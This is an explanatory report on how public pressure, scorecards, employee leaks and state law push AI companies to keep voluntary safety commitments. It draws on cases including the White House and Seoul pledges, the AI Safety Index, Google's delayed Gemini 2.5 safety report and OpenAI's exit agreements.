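# Public pressure and the enforcement of AI companies' safety commitments

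## What AI companies have promised and why they might keep their word

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company about how it will develop, test, release or govern its systems. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google and Meta, have promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, reward outsiders who report flaws, and hold back a model whose risks they cannot control. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with the stated purpose of benefiting humanity, which is also a promise about whom the company serves.

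Most of these commitments are voluntary. No law required them, and breaking them carries no penalty of its own, so they are easy to make but hard to rely on. A promise to test for longer is hardest to keep when a rival is about to launch. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors companies' commitments and publicises breaches, argued in its launch announcement that competition pushes even safety-minded companies to cut corners, and that regulation, the usual remedy, is arriving too slowly. Its founder proposed public pressure on individual companies in the meantime.

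Pressure works through leverage, which is the loss that outsiders can credibly impose on a company if it refuses their demands or breaks its word. A concession is a change the company makes to its terms or conduct in response, and a reversal is a later withdrawal or weakening of that concession.

### Six kinds of promise, from weakest to strongest in law

Far fewer people can take a company to court for breaking a promise than can complain about it, because a court first asks whether the person suing has standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim.

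Public statements have the least legal force. A chief executive who tells an interviewer that safety comes first has made no contract with the listener. A safety framework is more exact. It is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated risk level, but the company writes the policy alone and can change it without anyone else's consent. AI companies have also made pledges to governments, including at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. These pledges committed the companies to a common text but gave officials no right to sue.

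Even voluntary promises like these can have legal consequences. Under consumer-protection laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, a false safety claim can be unlawful because it misleads customers, even if the company had no obligation to make it. A company that describes tests it never ran risks liability, but one that sincerely announces a plan and openly drops it a year later is much harder to hold liable.

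A corporate charter is the founding document that a company files with a state, and it binds the directors. The value of a safety clause in a charter depends on the kind of company. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its money, stakes in other businesses and inventions are charitable assets, which it must use for its stated purpose. Because there is no owner to object if the managers sell those assets too cheaply or put them to another use, American law gives that job to each state's attorney general. The attorney general is the state's chief law officer, who supervises charities, enforces consumer-protection law, and can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it.

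A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. Directors who consider the public purpose and then choose the more profitable course have usually met this duty. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders with a minimum holding (2% of the shares in an unlisted company) can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, but members of the public, whom the purpose is meant to benefit, cannot.

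An agreement with an attorney general turns broad supervisory powers into specific terms. The official drops an objection to something the company wants and gets written promises in return, as California's attorney general did in the memorandum of understanding (MOU) with OpenAI of 27 October 2025. A statutory duty has the most force, because the legislature decides who enforces it and sets the penalty for a breach. A statute can also make a weaker promise legally binding, as California's SB 53 does by requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. State statutes are vulnerable to federal pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

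| Commitment | Who can see a breach | Who has standing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Anyone, if the promise is specific and the conduct is public | Nobody for the breach itself; an attorney general, and sometimes customers, if the statement misled buyers | Bad publicity; fines or refunds if a court finds deception |
| Published safety framework | Outsiders can see whether reports appear; mostly staff can see whether the tests took place | Nobody for the breach itself; an attorney general, and sometimes customers, if the text misled buyers | Bad publicity; fines or refunds if a court finds deception |
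| Pledge to governments | Officials and watchdog groups, from what the company publishes | Nobody for the breach itself | Lost goodwill; a stronger case for regulation |
| Clause in a corporate charter | Directors and staff; shareholders who use their inspection rights | Shareholders (in a Delaware PBC, those above the minimum holding); for a nonprofit, the attorney general | An injunction; in a nonprofit, sometimes removal of directors |
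| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general, through the reports and access that the agreement grants | The attorney general who signed it | Depends on the terms: a court order to comply, or a return to the original dispute |
| Statutory duty | The enforcing official, through compulsory filings and whistleblowers | The official whom the statute names; sometimes private citizens | Fines that the statute sets; an injunction |

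A state can sue a company over dangerous conduct even if the company made no promise about it. The state can allege a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

The table ranks commitments by legal force but leaves out their content, which matters just as much. The White House pledges included rewards for outsiders who find flaws. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that the wording of this pledge was very loose. A reward scheme that excludes many flaws in the models themselves arguably complies. A precise sentence in a blog post can constrain a company more than a vague one in its charter, because everyone can tell when the company has broken the precise one.

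### The arithmetic of pressure

Suppose a company cares only about money and faces a demand. It concedes when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the other side carries out its threat, *L* is the loss if it does, and *C* is the cost of conceding. After the company has made a promise it has a different choice to make. It keeps the promise when

*d* × *F* > *G*

where *d* is the chance that someone detects a breach, *F* is the penalty that follows, and *G* is the gain from breaking the promise. The penalty need not be a fine. Departing staff, lost customers and a hostile legislature all count.

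The figures in this example are invented. A company wants to complete a large deal, and a state official demands safety terms that will cost it $2 billion. If the company refuses, there is a 20% chance that the official goes to court and stops the deal, which would cost the company $15 billion. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of $3 billion, more than the cost of the terms, so the company concedes. It would concede as long as the chance of losing the deal was above about 13%.

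Once the deal closes, the official can still sue but can no longer stop the deal, and the company's possible loss falls to $1 billion. At the same 20% chance, refusing the same demand now has an expected cost of $200 million, so the company would refuse. It would do so even if the lawsuit were certain. An official whose leverage comes from being able to block a deal therefore has to secure lasting terms before it closes.

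Afterwards, the chance of detection and the penalty hold the company to those terms. If breaking them would save the full $2 billion and outsiders have an even chance of noticing, the penalty must exceed $4 billion to deter the company. If only a few insiders could tell, and the chance of discovery were one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion. No ordinary fine comes close to that, so an official drafting such terms may get more from inspection rights than from a larger penalty clause.

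This arithmetic leaves out the risk that remains after a company concedes. A concession is worth making only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. If the official in the example were still 10% likely to go to court after getting the terms, the concession would avert $1.5 billion of expected loss but cost $2 billion, and the company should refuse. Campaigners who keep attacking a company after it gives way therefore give their next target less reason to concede.

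A larger objection is that a company's decisions come from many people, who do not act only on calculation. Founders have convictions, directors have legal duties, and engineers may refuse to ship a model they think unsafe. People inside a company may keep a promise because they believe in it, even when the inequality implies that the company should break it. They may also fail to keep a promise they support because nobody organised the work.

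### What boycotts cost their targets

Researchers have tested parts of this logic on older industries. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, studied why some companies concede to boycotts. He used boycotts of publicly traded companies that five US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Most of the targets did not concede. Of the 144 firms in the sample, 53 (37%) did, according to a Kellogg School account quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Later summaries, including Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), put the success rate nearer a quarter. The lower figure may be a share of boycotts rather than of firms.

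Media attention best predicted which companies conceded, and it mattered more when a company's reputation had recently declined. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, then tried to measure how boycotts affected share prices, using data on 133 boycotts with 189 targets. He predicted each target's share price movement from its relation to the whole market over the preceding 239 days, and compared the prediction with the actual movement on the day the boycott was announced and the day after. He excluded cases in which other important news, such as an earnings report, came out in the same two days.

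Shares fell 0.46% further than expected, on average. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a loss of $460 million. Directors would notice a loss of that size, but many of the changes activists demand would cost far more.

A large sponsoring organisation, a street demonstration or a celebrity made no detectable difference to that first fall. Companies with more employees lost more, and companies with plenty of free cash lost less. Firms that ranked well on *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies had some initial protection, but the top group then drew 4.4 times as much further coverage as unranked firms. Each article that had already appeared deepened the share-price fall around the next day of reporting by about 0.63%. A large organisation did help here, because boycotts by large groups drew coverage at more than ten times the rate of those by informal groups.

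Protests follow a similar pattern. *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (King and Soule, 2007) examined protests against companies over 28 years, and BYU News reported an average fall in share price of 0.4% to 1.0%. The researchers had expected bigger protests to do more damage but found no such effect, which is encouraging for a small watchdog group with good press contacts.

This evidence fits the idea that companies concede when the threatened loss grows, and that the loss comes more from damage to their reputation than from lost sales. It does not show that companies weighed the loss against the cost of conceding, because nobody measured that cost. Some concessions in the data cost little. Toyota withdrew an advertisement in 2001 after Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott, and promised to raise its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%. Delaying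 an AI model by months would be a much larger concession.

The sample also makes boycotts look more successful than they are, because it includes only those that a national newspaper covered, and the rest presumably won less often. Journalists may also write more about boycotts that already seem likely to win, so coverage may be partly a sign of success and only partly its cause. The data end in 2005. King has since suggested, in remarks that the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research reported, that with so many companies now under attack from both political sides, a target might do better to wait for the news to move on.

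A company can also respond to pressure with words. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 boycotts and found that the targets significantly increased their public claims of good conduct, apparently to dilute the bad coverage. On Kellogg Insight's podcast *The Insightful Leader* (2021), King described research on consumer safety in which more companies announced new policies than carried them out. Those that fell short lacked internal support or know-how. The number of promises activists win is therefore a poor measure of how many promises companies keep.

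### Whether food companies kept their word on eggs

The campaigns for cage-free eggs offer a long record of promises with deadlines. Animal-advocacy groups pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and more than 2,750 companies agreed. The Midas Project's founder, who came from animal advocacy, took these campaigns as the model for AI. Campaigners threatened to expose a named company for falling short of what its customers already believed, then used its promise to press its competitors. The group's first big campaign used this method against Cognition, a start-up that had an autonomous coding agent called Devin and, as far as the group could find, no published safety policy. The founder wanted a company too small to ignore the campaign, and compared the choice to that of animal groups that began with local restaurants serving foie gras and worked up to McDonald's.

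By July 2025, companies had met 92% of the cage-free egg pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before, even though most of them carried no legal penalty. Sarfas (2025) reported this in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* for the advocacy group The Humane League. The figure is based on 1,147 companies, according to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report*.

The figure needs some discounting, partly because it gives a small café chain the same weight as a multinational. When Betts posted the result on an online forum, one reader noted that it would overstate progress if the companies that handle the most eggs were the most likely to fall short. Another observed that the count runs to July 2025 and so includes companies that kept their promises late. Some companies that kept a promise were also obeying the law. The European Union banned battery cages from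 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones, and ten US states have banned cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* raises such laws as a confounding factor.

Then many cage-free egg pledges came due in 2025, and the record got worse. Humane World for Animals says in *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* that the US grocery chain missed its deadline. Hershey and Campbell's reached 100% cage-free, but Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods missed the deadline, removed their policies and stopped reporting, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). Mukha (2026) reports in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* that most companies that had promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 have not delivered.

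The clearest evidence comes from companies that kept a promise in one place and broke it in another. In November 2026 campaigners named ten multinationals that had pledged to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 and had not confirmed doing so in Asia. Their press release, *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), draws on the companies' own figures. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but 7% in Asia and Oceania as of 2023, the latest year available, and has said it will end its global commitment. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels met its pledge in 2025, but none in Greater China did. Kraft Heinz's new policy covers only North America and Europe. The caterer Sodexo has moved its deadline to as late as 2035 for countries where supply is still developing. Campaigners chose these ten because they had fallen short, so the list can't be used to estimate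 how often companies break such pledges, but it does allow a comparison of how the same company handled the same promise under different conditions.

The compliance inequality predicts this pattern. Where cage-free eggs are plentiful and campaigners are strong, a company saves little by breaking its promise and risks a good deal. Where the eggs are scarce and few customers are watching, the savings outweigh the risk. The companies would say that they could not get the eggs, and in some countries that may well be true, since advocates also acknowledge supply problems. Either way, companies weakened or abandoned their promises where keeping them became expensive, and they did so quietly, by postponing the date, narrowing the scope or deleting a web page.

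### How AI companies differ from food companies

Customers' threats to leave carry less weight with AI companies than with makers of ordinary consumer goods. Only a few companies make the most capable models, a business that has built its software around one of them cannot switch quickly, and the rival it switches to may be no safer. With so few companies, a single holdout can also undermine an industry standard. But the small number lets a watchdog group follow all of them closely.

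Another difference is that King's estimates come entirely from companies with a public share price, while several leading AI developers have raised their money from private investors. These developers have no daily share price that could fall after bad publicity, so any loss may not show until their next round of fundraising. Google, Meta and Microsoft do have listed shares, along with a great deal of cash and very large workforces. In King's data, share prices fell less at companies with more cash and more at companies with more employees.

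Campaigners for cage-free eggs could photograph a hen in a cage, and most people who saw the picture already disapproved. Many AI safety commitments are harder to illustrate because they concern accidents and misuse that have not happened yet. The Midas Project conceded at its launch that public worry about AI has little connection with people's everyday experience of the products. A breach is also harder to establish than a breach of a cage-free pledge, because experts can disagree about whether a company tested a model adequately, and the company runs the tests on its own computers before outsiders have seen the model.

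A reader of The Midas Project's announcement argued that AI companies probably care less than food companies do about their public image and more about new regulation and losing staff to competitors, so campaigners should target employees, officials and investors. The reader also doubted that campaigns could move a company that sells mainly to other businesses. The project's founder replied that animal groups had done best with such companies, the caterers that serve hospitals and universities, where one unhappy client can cancel a contract worth millions. The reader conceded this, but the point about staff and regulators stands. AI companies compete hard for a small pool of researchers, who can resign and who often know about a broken promise before outsiders do. State officials also have power over some AI companies that egg campaigners never had over supermarkets, because a business that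 grew out of a charity cannot easily restructure while the attorney general who supervises the charity's assets objects.

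## Checking whether companies keep their promises

Watchdog groups and academics try to detect broken promises by comparing companies' public records with their pledges. They turn loosely worded promises into questions with definite answers, look for public evidence, score each company and publish the scores. They cannot fine anyone, so a low score matters only if it reaches someone who can impose a loss on the company, such as a legislator or an engineer who could leave for a rival.

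### Thirty questions about the White House pledges

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to monitor what they did next. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check. It covered all 16 signatories and counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

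The White House's three-page text did not define what would count as keeping any of the promises, so Wang and colleagues turned it into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text.

| What the companies promised | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
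| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and teach people about it | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% |

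(Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.)

The companies promised, for example, to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of a product. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point for this if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Google and Inflection got the point because they had built trust and safety assessments into their launch preparations and let these teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team it had created four years earlier, but did not get the point because it gave no clear evidence that the team had any power. Amazon described training its employees on fairness and privacy, which did not count either. Fourteen of the 16 companies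 did not get the point, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole group settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 76% is weaker agreement than it sounds. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the pledges.

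OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The average score was 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published, and 53% or 54% in other versions of the paper.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The first group had slightly longer to publish its documents, but both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect instead that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores overstate how much the pledges changed, because they include things the companies would have done anyway.

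Companies averaged only 17% on securing model weights. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks, although the researchers were inconsistent about Palantir, giving it zero in their text and 100% in their results table. (Counting it at 100% would raise the average to 23%.) A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, so the company may have done nothing, or it may have secured its weights without publishing the details. Companies have good reason not to reveal their security measures to potential thieves, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything.

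How strongly a company's silence suggests a broken promise therefore depends on the promise. A scheme to reward outsiders for finding flaws would be useless if it were secret, because nobody would know to apply. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment too, and those zeros are much better evidence that the companies had not done what they promised.

Some scores are also too generous. Amazon got a point for watermarking audio because its main model could not produce audio. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a US government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

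The overall score also gives seven points to public reporting and three to protecting model weights, because the White House wrote more about reporting. If each commitment counted equally, Microsoft would move ahead of Google. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is too wide for such scoring choices to matter, but a difference of three or four points between companies ranked next to each other means little.

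Companies' own assessments have been more favorable. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program but didn't specify whether it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic has a web page that lists what it has done to meet each of its commitments, which at least lets critics dispute specific claims.

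Researchers can also ask companies directly. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a law and policy institute, emailed companies that had signed voluntary AI agreements and asked them to describe their efforts on each numbered commitment. This lets a company point to work that researchers missed, though it still relies on the company's own account. Wang and colleagues propose making such reporting routine. Six months after making a pledge, each signatory would publish what it has done.

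### A deadline at Seoul

The next big set of pledges was easier to check because it included a promise to publish a document by a set date. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published. Among other things, they promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

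On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project published grades for all sixteen companies. It checked each company's published policy against the components of the pledge and found that ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly met all of them. Six companies got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

The group also praised the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. But it found that the thresholds in all the policies, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, were vague and left risks out. The finding that thresholds were too vague is a judgement with which a company could reasonably disagree, unlike the factual finding of whether it had published a policy.

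At least two companies published their policies within days of the deadline, which suggests that a fixed date prompts companies to act. The bad grades had less visible effect. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Only ten of them were original signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu (now Z.ai), were missing from METR's list ten months after their promise fell due. The tracker did reach officials at ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, which cited it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), but ITU has no power over the companies.

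### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, covers more than any one pledge. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for much tighter control of advanced AI. For the fourth edition (2026), its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results and press reports. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters it might not have published, such as its whistleblowing policy and its use of models before release.

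The institute's staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. Reviewers could choose how much weight to give each indicator, so they could focus on what mattered and give less weight to things such as a company's paperwork. This freedom makes the grades harder to reproduce than Wang and colleagues' scores. The institute publishes the evidence but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or is the average of a B and a D.

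| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Grade, December 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

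Small changes in this table deserve little attention. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, yet the institute's discussion of the results still lists its grade as a C+. The July edition also added one reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct had not.

All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than any of the four that did not. This is partly because answering is one of the 37 indicators used to grade them, though careful companies may also be more willing to answer. xAI stopped answering and fell from a D to an F, but the grade alone does not show how much of the drop came from not answering.

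But candour can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which the institute listed as a gap. The other companies disclosed nothing about this, so the reviewers had nothing as specific to criticise.

The edition's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. This finding is firmer than the grades because it comes from comparing companies' old policies with their new ones. One reviewer thought Anthropic's 2026 policy change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

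Even so, Anthropic kept its C+ and first place, and its B- for safety frameworks was the highest grade in that area. Its framework was still the most detailed. The reviewers graded against absolute standards, but readers see a ranking, and a company can weaken a promise without losing its position if its main rivals do the same.

The reviewers were most critical of companies' plans for controlling future systems that might match or exceed human abilities, and gave no company more than a D+ in this area. They also found that no company had run controlled experiments on whether its current flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm. Almost none had gotten a truly independent review of its safety tests, partly because companies often pay the outside testers.

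Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was publicly warning about it at a UN conference the same week. The institute's views also affect the choice of indicators. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can test its models thoroughly and still oppose such a ban. But this is one of 37 indicators, and a panel with different views would still find that Mistral had published no safety framework.

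Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to build in. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk. The objection to the index has some merit where the index gives credit for safeguards that a company can maintain only by running the model itself, but it does not explain why the framework Mistral promised at Seoul is missing.

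### Google and the missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat rival systems on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report. Fortune (2025) reported the omission on 9 April and connected it to the 2023 White House pledges, in which Google had agreed to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the industry's best existing models. Google had marketed Gemini 2.5 Pro as such a model.

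Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, had already told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental", that Google had run safety tests, and that it would publish a report with the full launch. Days earlier, however, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, as TIME later reported.

Google published its first report on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The eight-page report had only a short section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. This document was the first to mention outside testers, but it did not name them.

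In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, accused Google of violating the spirit of the first Seoul commitment and explicitly breaking the eighth. The first commits companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and the eighth commits them to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment.

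The charge under the first clause is weak, because the clause requires an assessment before release and Google said it had made one. The second charge is much stronger. Google published further technical reports between April and June without naming any testers, and did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute had been involved. Google could argue that the clause sets no deadline for the explanation, but an explanation is of little use if it comes months after the public starts using a model.

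PauseAI called a protest for 30 June and advertised it as its biggest yet, with more than 100 people. Its British members also emailed their MPs. On 29 August the group released an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). The signatories, including former defence secretary Des Browne, asked Google to set a timetable for publishing safety reports and to define deployment so that it covers "experimental" releases.

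Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It also gave the names of the model's testers, which it had withheld since April: the AI Security Institute and the private groups Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release.

This was a small concession, and Google probably made it because of pressure. It had left the question about the institute unanswered in April and answered it in August, when TIME was about to publish the complaint of 60 legislators. Naming four organisations had almost no downside for Google. Its statement to TIME did not offer a timetable, which could have delayed a future launch.

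When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named the same four organisations in its announcement and said that the institute had received early access. This was better practice on the point in dispute. The campaign is harder to credit for this change than for the August reply, because by then the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models had begun to apply and California had passed SB 53, so Google had legal reasons to document its testing. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found Google's safety reports less detailed than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of its reviewers noted that there was no formal audit.

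Other companies were also late. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and took 22 days to publish a safety report, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is in London. That made sense for a group whose members could protest outside DeepMind's office and write to their own legislators, but it means the attention a company receives may have little to do with how badly it has behaved.

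### What a bad grade costs

The British legislators had possible leverage because Parliament can turn a voluntary commitment into law, but the threat was weak in 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time of the letter, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, however, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to align itself with the Trump administration. Google could reasonably guess that refusing a timetable would not make legislation more likely.

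Scorecards have the same difficulty, since they don't change the penalty for a breach. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an interest in believing this, and gave no example of a changed decision. The companies' participation is better evidence that they care about their grades, although filling in a survey is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Five companies answered for the December 2025 edition, which was a first, and five answered in 2026. Cumming (2025), writing for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the 2025 participation a win for transparency.

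Since 2015, the group Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecoms companies on how they treat users' rights, and its record suggests a more modest role for scorecards. For a 2024 study cited by Wang and colleagues, Kogen read the group's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the ranking helped social movements by giving them clear, newsworthy information to use in their own campaigns. PauseAI used the Gemini timeline in the same way. A finding can also carry legal weight if a statute covers the promise, which is why it mattered that the Midas Project alleged in 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53.

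Even with better scoring, assessments would still depend on companies' own accounts. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded leaks and press reports so that each company would control the evidence used to judge it. The Future of Life Institute used investigative journalism, but it acknowledges it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true. If a company described a safety test it had never run, it would probably get credit for the test until an employee or a journalist revealed otherwise.

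## Leaks, press reports and employees' protests

Employees can give journalists the internal documents that scorecards lack, and the shortage of AI researchers makes their threats to leave credible. But employees who speak out risk their jobs, and at OpenAI they once also risked losing equity they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or disclosing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the part of their stake they had already earned. Piper (2024) revealed this in Vox on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. According to the story, an employee's equity was "likely worth millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

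The arrangement had stayed out of public view because anyone who signed the agreement would break its secrecy clause by describing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, had refused to sign, which left him free to talk but put his equity at risk.

OpenAI gave way within a week. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI was already changing its documents. Piper then published a second story, this time based on company documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* set that story beside his apology. Altman's signature was on papers that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity, which made his claim of ignorance harder to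 believe.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". It also confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

The release covered only one-way promises, in which the employee alone agreed not to criticise, and left in place any agreement that bound both sides. OpenAI had written to a majority of former staff, but some outsiders suspected that it had left out its best-known critics, who would have been unable to say so. Former staff still had to keep the company's confidential information secret. OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity also did not guarantee that they could sell it. The company's shares were not listed, so critics wanted a written assurance that former staff could take part in the sales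 it organised.

This concession was unusually easy to win. Piper had the documents, so OpenAI could not dispute their contents. Also, if OpenAI really had never cancelled anyone's equity, giving up the power to do so did not cost it money or delay any product.

Refusing to make the change would have made it harder for OpenAI to recruit. Equity is a large part of an AI researcher's pay, and a stake that an employer can take back after a critical remark is worth less than the same stake at a rival. That OpenAI worried about this is an inference, but it fits what the company did. Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns since the Vox story, and OpenAI notified current as well as former staff of the change.

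### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen AI workers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws cover reports of illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal.

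The signatories wanted AI companies to drop every ban on risk-related criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted staff to be free to raise concerns in public, provided they protected trade secrets. Their most demanding request was that companies not punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. A company that accepted this would let its employees decide when to reveal its secrets, a much larger concession than dropping an equity clause it says it never used.

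The letter's clearest effects were political. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, cited the letter and the exit agreements when they wrote to Altman the following month. In September Saunders (2024), a signatory who had resigned from OpenAI, attached the letter to his Senate testimony and called for an independent oversight body. California later gave some AI employees legal protection in SB 53.

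OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a week before the letter, as VentureBeat noted, so the letter did not prompt its creation. The SSC is a board committee that can now require safety measures or halt a release. More plausible causes are Vox's reporting and the earlier departures of two leaders of OpenAI's safety research.

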